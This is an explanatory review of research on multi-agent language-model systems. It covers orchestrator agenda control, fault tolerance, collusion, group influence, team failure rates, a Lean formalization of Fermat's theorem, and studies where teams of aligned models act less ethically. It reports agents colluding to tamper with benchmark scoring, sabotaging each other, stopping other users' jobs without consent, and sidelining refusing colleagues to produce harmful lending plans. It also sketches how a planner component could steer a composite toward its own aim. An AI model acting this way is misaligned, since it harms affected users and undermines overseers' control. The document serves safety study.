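Most existing designs have a leader, even those meant to survive faulty agents, according to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025). If the leader is faulty, the other agents have to vote down its proposals and start again with a new leader, which takes time. They may also accept a leader's mediocre answer when another agent had a better one. The paper proposes a leaderless design for these reasons, so a company may have reason to avoid a powerful orchestrator even if it isn't worried about capture.

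### Control of the voting order

A coordinator with a narrow task can still have a lot of power. Suppose the planner schedules the votes on suppliers but can't vote itself. The forecaster, the negotiator and the checker first choose between two suppliers, then between the winner and the third. Their preferences are circular, as described earlier, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

| Supplier the planner wants | First vote | Second vote |
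|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B |
| B | C beats A | B beats C |
| C | A beats B | C beats A |

The planner can make any supplier win by holding that supplier back until the second vote. Every component votes honestly and the planner counts correctly, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with the votes.

The components could defend themselves by looking ahead. If the first vote is between B and C, the negotiator can work out that B would then lose to A, the negotiator's last choice, so it votes for C even though it prefers B, and C wins both rounds. But a planner that expects this can still get any result by changing the order of the votes. To get A, for example, it would start with C against A.

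The planner can determine the outcome without having an aim. It might follow a sensible-looking rule of comparing the rival suppliers first and then comparing the winner with the current supplier. With these preferences, the current supplier always wins under that rule, whichever one it is.

This power grows when the group has more than one quantity to decide. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey studied majority votes on options that differ in several dimensions. He then proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) that a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other.

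Suppose the panel must choose the length of a steel contract and how much steel to keep in stock. The forecaster's ideal is a 20-day contract with 20 days of stock, the negotiator's is a 60-day contract with 20 days of stock, and the checker's is a 20-day contract with 60 days of stock. Each votes for whichever plan is closer to its ideal, measured as straight-line distance on a graph of the two numbers. The planner starts with the first plan below and proposes the others in turn.

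| Plan (days of contract, days of stock) | Distance from forecaster's ideal | Distance from negotiator's ideal | Distance from checker's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 30, 11 | 13.5 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| 11, 11 | 12.7 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| 68, 68 | 67.9 | 48.7 | 48.7 |

Each plan beats the one above it by two votes to one, yet all three components prefer the first plan to the last. The planner also has to control when the voting stops, because all three would vote to return to the first plan if they could.

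Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, take McKelvey's result to mean that whoever controls the agenda can almost always get the outcome they want. The exception is when one option would beat every other in a direct vote, because that option wins whatever the order of the votes. Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, note that the conditions for such an option arise fairly naturally in politics. They would also arise on a panel whose models differ only in how strict they are, since the middle model's choice would win.

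People are vulnerable to this kind of control in practice. Charles Plott and Michael Levine's *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of their membership in a flying club. The club had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote from a few hundred options, and they had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that controlling the agenda can be enough to control a group's decision, though they didn't know how widely this holds. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) describes the effect as clear in experiments that severely restricted conversation among the members, but less well supported in richer settings.

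A company can easily stop an orchestrator from choosing the order of votes by fixing the order in advance or setting it at random. The orchestrator's other powers, such as writing the questions and deciding what each component sees, are harder to limit because they are much of its job.

### How many faulty components a group can survive

A composite might also resist capture by outvoting the bad component. The classic result on how many good components this takes comes from a 1982 paper by three computer scientists, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. They assume that a faulty component may do anything, including telling different colleagues different things. If f components are faulty, the sound ones can be sure of agreeing only if the total number of components, n, satisfies

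n ≥ 3f + 1

A system of three components therefore can't tolerate even one fault. Suppose the planner tells the negotiator to buy, and the checker reports that the planner told it not to buy. Either the checker's report is false or the planner gave two different orders, and the negotiator can't tell which. The negotiator has to follow the order it received, because the planner may be working correctly. A working checker has to follow its own order for the same reason, so a faulty planner can make the two act differently. With a fourth component, the three that receive orders can compare them and follow the majority, so one faulty component can no longer make the others act differently.

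Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit. The checker could then show the negotiator the planner's signed order, which would prove that the planner had sent conflicting orders. A company that runs all its own components could add signatures fairly easily.

The result guarantees agreement but not good judgment. Lamport and colleagues also point out that majority voting makes a system reliable only if its sound parts produce the same output from the same input. Language models often produce different outputs from the same input. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 honest agents to agree on a number while 2 others tried to prevent agreement. The formula would allow for 7 disruptive agents. Yet the honest agents, all running on a small Llama model, agreed in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on how random the model's output was. When software removed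 the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, the honest agents agreed every time. That filter suited the test well because the disruptive agents had instructions to push toward the extremes.

Blocking a decision is also easier than steering it. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four disruptive agents to a group of eight, the group usually failed to agree but rarely settled on an invalid number. This is only mildly reassuring about capture, because the researchers told the disruptive agents to prevent agreement, not to steer the group toward a number of their own.

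The formula is less useful for copies of one model, because they tend to fail together. Suppose each component fails on 5% of orders. If the failures are independent, a group of four, which can survive one failure, breaks down on 1.4% of orders, and a group of ten, which can survive three, breaks down on 0.1%. But if all the copies fail on the same orders, both groups break down on 5%, and adding more copies doesn't help.

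Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli estimates that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the formula, nine components can survive two faults, but 2.2 is, loosely speaking, fewer than the four components needed to survive one.

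### Whether the components would collude

A component that can't outvote the others might get their cooperation instead. Drexler considers this possibility in superintelligent systems that answer questions and might deceive people to pursue their own objectives. He argues that such collusion would be fragile, and lists five conditions that favor it and five that disrupt it. The last column of the table below applies these conditions to a purchasing system made of four prompts to one model.

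| | Favors collusion | Disrupts collusion | Four prompts to one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Few | Many | Few |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Depends on whether the checker has a veto |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Same training, different instructions |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to all | Made once and mostly hidden | Repeated, and visible in any shared log |
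| Knowledge of these conditions | Common to all | Largely missing | Probably common, if the model can guess that its colleagues are copies |

Drexler thinks good engineering naturally leads to the conditions that disrupt collusion. Someone who wants good answers will have several different systems propose solutions and different critics attack them, and any one critic could expose a deception. They will also naturally use fixed systems that don't remember earlier problems, and give each one only the information its task requires. Under these conditions, he argues, adding untrusted components can make the whole more trustworthy.

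The purchasing system in the table has most of the conditions that favor collusion. The company could change several of them without changing the model, by erasing the components' memory between orders, restricting their messages and giving the checker a veto. But while the components share a model, the company couldn't give them different training, and more copies would add participants but not diversity.

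Drexler also answers a worst-case objection, that superintelligent systems would infer that others like themselves exist and coordinate without communicating. He replies that they would also infer that systems unlike themselves exist, including rivals and critics, and would conclude that collusion was too risky. This is a good reply for a composite with varied components, but a composite of copies may contain no unlike systems to make collusion risky.

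Having many agents may not offer much protection when they can communicate freely. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring.

### How far one agent can shift a group

Researchers have begun to measure influence within groups of language models, usually by giving some agents an aim or opinion and watching what the others do. These experiments can show how easily some agents could take over a group, but not how often a component would develop a lasting aim by itself.

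Passaro and colleagues measured how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. They simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same one of two words. Each agent based its choice on its last five meetings, with probabilities taken from one of four language models. Most of the population started out agreed on one word, while the stubborn agents always used the other. On a network where a few agents had far more connections than the rest, the share of stubborn agents needed to flip the population at least half the time depended heavily on their positions:

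| Position of the stubborn agents | Median share needed |
|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% |
| Chosen at random | 16% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% |

Earlier experiments, in which any agent could meet any other, gave thresholds from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. An orchestrator is usually the best-connected component of its composite, so these results support the critics' concern about orchestrators. But 3% of this population is still 300 agents, and the other agents had little reason to resist because they gained only by matching their partners.

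A leader's position may matter even more when the members do hold firm views. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) simulated groups of advisers, some of them with a leader. The agents tended to keep their initial preferences, so the group's structure and its rule for combining opinions determined the outcome. In one group, the members spent many rounds working out a stricter policy, but the outcome still matched the leader's initial position. This is a single example, but it resembles what the planner achieved by scheduling votes.

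Persuasiveness seems to be less of an advantage. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models played Werewolf, a game in which two of the eight players, the werewolves, secretly work against the rest. The players discuss who the werewolves are and vote on whom to eliminate. Models that scored as more persuasive on a questionnaire won between 40% and 51% of their games, while more accommodating models won between 54% and 57%.

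He and colleagues then fixed which models played which roles and ran 20 games for each arrangement. The honest players won 90% of games in their best two arrangements with persuasive werewolves, but only 55% in two arrangements with accommodating ones. The models may also differ in general ability, so their manner may not explain the whole gap. But the result suggests that an agreeable component with a hidden aim could be harder to notice than a forceful one.

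In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents made up a third of the members of otherwise human groups. The people adjusted more than the agents did, so the groups moved toward the agents' starting point. The most influential agents adapted to their partners early on and became firmer later, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain their influence. Agents that ran on a smaller, weaker model had much less influence. If that pattern holds more widely, a company that uses its most capable model as the orchestrator gives the most influential component the most powerful position.

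## How systems of language-model agents fail and succeed

A component that takes control of a composite system gains little if the system can't pursue any goal for long, and early systems of language-model agents often couldn't. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven open-source systems, including ChatDev, whose agents play the designers, programmers and testers of a software company. Six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, though the tasks differed from system to system.

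To find out why, the researchers collected transcripts of the agents' work, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Annotators started without a list of possible failures. They labeled whatever went wrong in over 150 transcripts from five systems, comparing labels as they went, until further transcripts added nothing new. When three annotators independently applied the first version of the resulting list, their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. After several rounds of redefining the failures, they reached 0.88. A language model that applied the final list scored 0.77 for agreement with the experts.

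The list has 14 types of failure in three groups. Flaws in how developers specified the system made up 42% of the failures, misalignment between agents 37%, and poor checking of results 21%. Another diagram in the same paper gives 37%, 31% and 31% for these groups, so only the rough proportions are reliable.

### Lost goals and weak models

These groups are meant to help developers fix their systems. For the dispute over goals, it matters more whether a failure shows that the agents had no lasting common goal or only that a model was bad at its job. A team that doesn't know when to stop may lack a common goal. A checker that misreads a result may have the right goal and too little skill. Sorted that way, the failures look like this:

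| What the failure suggests | Failures, with their share of the total | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| The team lost its goal or never shared one | Not knowing when to stop (9.8%), stopping too early (7.8%), drifting off the task (7.2%), losing earlier messages (3.3%), restarting the conversation (2.3%), withholding information (1.7%), leaving an assigned role (0.5%), ignoring another agent (0.2%) | 33% |
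| A model lacked skill | Acting against its own reasoning (14.0%), checking too little (6.8%), checking wrongly (6.7%) | 27% |
| Either | Repeating steps (17.1%), not asking for clarification (11.7%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.0%) | 40% |

Some of the failures could be classified differently, but very few look like agents working at cross purposes. Withholding information and ignoring another agent together account for less than 2% of failures. Mostly, the agents lost track of what they were doing. This gives little support to the skeptics' view that the parts of a system pull in different directions, although the developers had given every agent the same task and so had little reason to expect conflict.

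Some failures are not evidence about a system's goals. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system called AgentVerse running on a small Qwen model. On two of three tests, more than half of its errors were formatting errors, in which a model did not write its answer in the form the software required. A better model would probably avoid most of these.

Other failures may come from the way early systems shared a conversation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that repeated steps, lost messages and restarts depend on a shared process, and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Those three make up 23% of the total. But agents that keep private records and work for different people fail in new ways. For example, one of them may have the ability a task needs without anyone discovering it.

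Cemri and colleagues tried to repair some systems by clarifying the agents' roles and changing how the agents were connected. ChatDev improved by 15.6% but remained unreliable. They conjecture that better models won't be enough either, because organizations of capable people also fail when badly designed. In a later post, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that automatic diagnoses based on their list helped developers improve performance by up to 53%. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* applied the list to 310 transcripts of agents handling computer outages. It describes a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, as failing "cleanly", but its transcripts still averaged 2.6 kinds of failure each.

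### One agent against a team

A list of a team's failures doesn't show whether one agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and computing budget. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final component joined their answers. Centralized teams had an orchestrator. In decentralized teams, the agents debated until they reached a consensus.

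| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Independent team | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The last three columns show the change relative to the single agent. Results on a sixth task, working from a computer's command line, were mixed. Averaged over all results, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously.

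Financial analysis is easy to split among agents, unlike the Minecraft tasks. One agent can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took an instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about the task.

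The study's most robust finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents usually made results worse. This fits Shah's expectation that integrated systems will overtake modular ones as models improve. However, each attempt had a small, fixed budget, averaging 4,800 tokens, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for the task. Kim and colleagues infer from the growth in the number of turns that such budgets limit useful team size to three or four agents.

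The limit on useful team size seems to depend on the task. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) let total token use grow with team size, and found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. This result concerns token use, not the quality of the applications.

In centralized teams doing web research, strong subagents under a weaker orchestrator outperformed weaker subagents under a strong orchestrator in all three developers' model families. If that holds for other work, a company that mixes strong and weak models could reduce the danger of a powerful orchestrator by keeping the strong models out of that role, which has the most control. But centralized teams of mixed models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of strong models.

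### How errors spread

The same study estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures don't measure the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, on 63% of tasks compared with 53%.

The independent teams did badly partly because nothing compared their answers. The final component joined the answers without a vote, so this was not a test of the averaging that removes scattered errors. In centralized teams, an orchestrator can compare the subagents' answers. These teams contradicted themselves at a rate of 9.1%, against 12.3% to 18.7% for the undivided baseline, and left out needed context at a rate of 8.3%, against 15.8% to 25.2%. By both measures, the divided system was more coherent.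 Adding side conversations between the subagents undid some of the benefit, and coordination failures rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

Each structure also fails in its own way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives three examples from forecasting. Agents that criticized one another dropped a minority view that was correct. In a chain, later agents stated a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Agents that had to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. These are single cases, but the failure in the chain is a familiar one. In the purchasing system, the forecaster might guess a supplier's reliability from two deliveries, the negotiator might state the guess as fact, and the planner might sign a ten-year contract based on it.

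### Eleven days on one theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents worked together for 11 days and translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This is more cooperation than one would expect from these studies. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Translating that proof had looked likely to take years, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that one mathematician held a five-year grant for it. The agents' translation has 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

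The first attempts failed in a way that resembled the failures Cemri and colleagues describe. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after the project switched to Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. The group's lab, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

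Each entry in the tree was one statement, with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top. An agent could prove a statement by assuming simpler ones, which then became open entries for other agents to prove. An agent that needed work could look for an open entry, so no agent had to remember the whole plan or ask another agent what to do next. Every entry also had a description in ordinary language, which helped agents find and reuse results.

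People did little of the mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, and that they occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. But people had designed the platform and decided to switch to it, and the agents were following a published version of Wiles's argument.

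Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how confident the agent is. It can't check whether a statement is true until there is a proof, so the agents usually reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma after arguing through a case without computing it. Another agent then computed that case and showed that the lemma was false. Anthropic doesn't report how often reviewers missed such errors, and Claude chose most of the published excerpts. A missed error would have wasted time but not made the result wrong, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false statement.

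Checking entries one at a time can miss circular proofs, even if the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose the proof of A assumes B, and the proof of B assumes A. Each proof passes on its own, but neither statement has been established. One agent explained to the team that "proved" on the platform was therefore not final, and that the whole tree still needed an independent recheck, including a search for circular proofs.

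### Whether division was the problem

The Fermat project succeeded with dozens of agents, while Kim and colleagues tried at most nine, which suggests that dividing a job among agents isn't enough to destroy a common goal. Earlier attempts at the project failed, and Anthropic attributes the later success to the way the agents shared the plan, not to a better model. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the successful run also used new supporting software and could reuse some of the earlier work. But a smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Agents on three personal Claude subscriptions, collaborating entirely through the platform, took three days to formalize another well-known theorem, about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes.

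Much of the early incoherence probably came from immature models and immature ways of organizing them. The Fermat agents had a record of what was finished, what was still open and what would count as the end. Without similar records, earlier agents repeated steps, lost their history and were confused about when to stop. The larger budget also mattered. The successful run used about six billion output tokens, more than a million times the average budget in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

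Some of the incoherence will remain, though. A team has no advantage over a single agent at crafting a Minecraft wall, however good the models are, because none of the work can be done in parallel. Mathematics suits teams unusually well, since different agents can work on different statements in a proof and a program can certify each one. A plan to seize power or evade shutdown would probably suit them less well, because opponents react, steps depend on how earlier ones turned out, and no program can certify that a person has been deceived. Skeptics can still argue that composites will be worse than unified agents at such plans, but they now have to base that argument on the kind of task rather than on division in general.

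### Goals that nobody assigned

The Fermat composite had a system-level goal by the predictive standard. It kept working toward a proof of the theorem when lemmas turned out to be false, planned routes failed or estimates were badly off. On the ninth day, agents found and corrected a false statement in one branch of the proof, and less than three hours later they had proved the whole branch. This goal was also represented in the components, unlike the purchasing system's drift toward its largest supplier. Within about two minutes of the end, five agents had separately looked up the status of the top of the tree, and one called it "the campaign's goal".

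The Fermat example removes one reason for reassurance, because it shows that a group of agents can pursue a distant goal for a long time. It is much weaker evidence that a group would acquire such a goal by itself. A person wrote the Fermat goal, the tree kept it visible to the agents, and Lean measured progress toward it. A goal that nobody assigned would start without any of that support. The supplier drift happens without it, but no part of the purchasing system would plan a way around an unfamiliar obstacle.

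However, the same support could also help a system pursue a goal that nobody assigned. Lean checks whether a statement follows, not whether the project needs it. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used about 29,500, but the platform accepted the other 800 too. Those were presumably harmless dead ends. But suppose the manufacturer ran its purchasing from a similar shared tree of tasks, and the planner had come to favor the largest supplier. It could add tasks that served that aim, such as collecting evidence against rivals, and the other components might carry them out as diligently as any others. The tasks would at least be in writing, so the head of purchasing could find them, but someone might have to read 30,000 entries to do so.

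## Whether teams of well-behaved models behave well

A group of agents can pursue the goal a person gave it and still do things that each agent would refuse to do alone. Developers train models to follow rules of conduct, such as not helping to cheat people, and mostly test the models one at a time. If that training has less effect when several copies of a model work together, the group could be more dangerous than its members even though none of them has a bad goal.

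Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, looked for this effect in 12 tasks where the most profitable answer would harm someone. They gave each task to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

### A consultancy and a software team

Ten of the tasks took place in a simulated consultancy. A client asked for a business plan, agents with roles such as cost analyst or web-search intern discussed it by email, and a communications director wrote the proposal. The researchers based each request on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so a regulator had alleged that the tempting answer was unlawful. The single agent received the list of roles and simulated the team's discussion before writing the proposal.

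Language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics questions came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. The researchers then converted both grades to a scale from 0 to 1.

In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coders, who approved each other's work. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other was to write one that recommends news articles, some of them false. These tasks needed no graders, because the researchers could run the finished program and count missed patients, costs, false articles and views. They had set up the data so that false articles usually attracted more views.

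The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (average of ten) | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams served the business better than single agents did but protected people less. With the newer Opus 4.5, this ethics gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings. On the news task, single agents and teams improved equally, so the gap stayed the same. Two OpenAI models showed no clear gap, but this isn't very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send their emails in the right format.

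One consultancy client was a bank that wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who extended their loans, refinanced or paid late fees. In the published example, the single agent refused to target these borrowers and suggested clearer loan terms and financial education. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 out of 7 for ethics. The team proposed seeking customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. The example is fairly typical. In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent's converted scores averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team's averaged 0.8 and 0.35.

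Some agents on the team had raised ethical concerns. The team responded by planning to document business reasons for the lending in case regulators asked, which made the lending easier to defend but no less harmful.

### Refusals and human ratings

On the original seven-point ethics scale, Opus 4.1 teams scored 2.92 points lower than single agents in the consultancy. Refusals explain only part of this gap. Single agents refused more often than teams, and refusals get nearly perfect ethics grades, but when Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points. It also held within individual tasks. On a request to expand a social media app, for example, single agents that wrote a plan averaged 6.53, while teams averaged 3.41.

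The model graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. To check this, the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams, and told them to judge what each plan would do if a company followed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the model graders' 0.85 and 0.42 for the same proposals. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study couldn't measure agreement between raters.

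One agent's refusal may not stop a team. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Suppose each of ten agents independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The project goes ahead about 0.1% of the time if a single refusal stops it, and about 99.9% of the time if the others can work around anyone who refuses. Copies of one model would tend to refuse together, so the real difference should be smaller. Still, the same agents can be very safe or very unsafe depending on whether each has a veto.

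### How a team loses a constraint

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how the work was divided. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while agents that searched the web or projected revenue mostly did their own jobs. A constraint tended to get lost if nobody wrote it into a subtask.

The news task is the clearest case. A single agent wrote a program that lowered the rank of articles likely to be false, and 20% of its recommendations were false. In the team, one agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal, but another wrote code that moved the articles most likely to be false to the top, and 88% of the team's recommendations were false.

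This looks more like a mistake than an attempt to make money. But because false articles attracted more views, the mistake raised total views from 2.7 million to 4.1 million, which raised the team's business score. The software tasks therefore can't show whether a team with a higher business score was trying harder to make money or had just failed to enforce a limit.

The researchers also found that agents failed to correct each other. Some ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and left the senders out of later discussions. Others accepted a harmful suggestion and added caveats, apparently because models trained to be helpful also try to help other agents. In one news run, an agent approved a colleague's script that maximized misinformation, although its own program was more balanced.

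Groups of agents may lose objections for the same reason they lose other information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the worse option, and facts that only one agent knew favored the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on most models chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, while groups running on Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. If ethical objections get lost in the same way, better models should lose fewer of them.

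### When safety is nobody's job

People are often slower to help in an emergency when others present could help instead. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this effect in AI teams with a manager and eight coders. Several of these researchers also worked on the earlier study, and the paper reuses its tasks, so their work extends that study but isn't an independent check of it.

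The goals of the sepsis task were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Sending everyone home would cost $50,000, half the $100,000 budget, and each treatment would add $3,500. A program could therefore treat at most 14 patients within the budget and catch at most half the cases. No program could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one each program missed.

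The table shows the difference between teams and single agents in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from the team's behavior on a different task.

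To find out why teams missed more patients, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the agents' transcripts. The model recorded whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, noticed that the program missed patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviors.

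Diffusion of responsibility explains the news results much less well, since the same adjustment reduced that gap only from 12 points to 10. No ordinary Mythos Preview team noticed that its news program was recommending misinformation, yet those teams had the smallest gap.

Even the sepsis experiment doesn't prove that a lack of testing caused the teams' different results, because the researchers observed whether agents tested their programs but didn't control it. A team that cared less about missed patients for some other reason would probably also test less. The experiment does show that putting agents in a team changed the result, because the researchers randomly assigned runs to teams or single agents.

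Staying within an assigned task is often good behavior. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and a coding agent that rewrote its colleagues' work whenever it disagreed would create other dangers. In the purchasing system, the negotiator might notice that a supplier's safety certificate looks forged but not report it, because certificates are the checker's job. If the checker only confirms that a certificate is attached, the order goes through.

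### Remedies that worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several obvious remedies, but none consistently brought teams back to the level of a single agent. They gave the agents a group chat, had them review each other's work, told reviewers to look specifically for safety problems, and told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program.

Making one coder the safety lead worked better. The safety lead could change any file and had to make sure that the finished program was safe. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points, more than the 24-point gap between ordinary teams and single agents. On the news task, it closed about two-thirds of the gap. In the consultancy, an ethics lead outside the normal chain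 of command raised Opus 4.1 teams above the single-agent level.

The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead. It didn't make agents test the program more often, so the researchers infer that it made them more cautious in their own parts of the work.

These results support Drexler's view that people can make a composite safe by designing its structure well. But the remedy lets one component see the whole system and overrule the others, which makes the team more like a unified agent. A component with a bad goal could also use that position to take control of the system. The study tested only Claude models, and the safety leads ran on the same model as the rest of the team, so it doesn't show how a team would behave with an untrustworthy lead.

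### One agent for each user

The agents in these teams all worked for the same client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each work for a different person but share something, such as a budget or a calendar. They compared such groups with a single coordinator that served everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings. For Claude Opus 5, three of the settings gave these results:

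| Setting and measure | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget (value of finished work, as a share of the best possible) | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for software changes (same measure) | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar, with medical details spread over several calls (share of urgent cases handled successfully) | 85% | 70% |

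In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. A coordinator honored one user's special request about twice as often as separate assistants did.

None of these outcomes required a bad goal. In the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient a later appointment because the day was full, although they could have moved a routine visit. When details were spread over several calls, Opus 5 agents missed some urgent cases, and in 80% of those, at least one agent had every fact showing the urgency by the end. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when agents received stricter booking instructions and advice on finishing bookings and acting on information from other callers, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

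Agents also harmed other users directly. In the computing setting, agents running on OpenAI and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Agents usually finished more valuable work in runs with such interference, so a good result for the group can hide bad behavior toward some of its members.

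The coordinator is a single agent, but it also knows everyone's requests and has the job of serving all of them. The separate agents have no common job, so their failure could come from lacking one rather than from being separate. Paliskara and colleagues partly tested this by adding a team lead told to maximize the total value of the finished work. Every version of the lead helped. When they also told the lead to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight users did better than the coordinator. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from nobody looking after the common interest, at least in smaller groups.

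Agents can even sabotage each other when their users' instructions conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. A single agent with all three instructions could have seen immediately that they conflicted.

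### Agents that influenced each other outside experiments

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reviews three real cases from the year to August 2026. Anderson concludes that safety properties "often fail to compose", meaning that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own.

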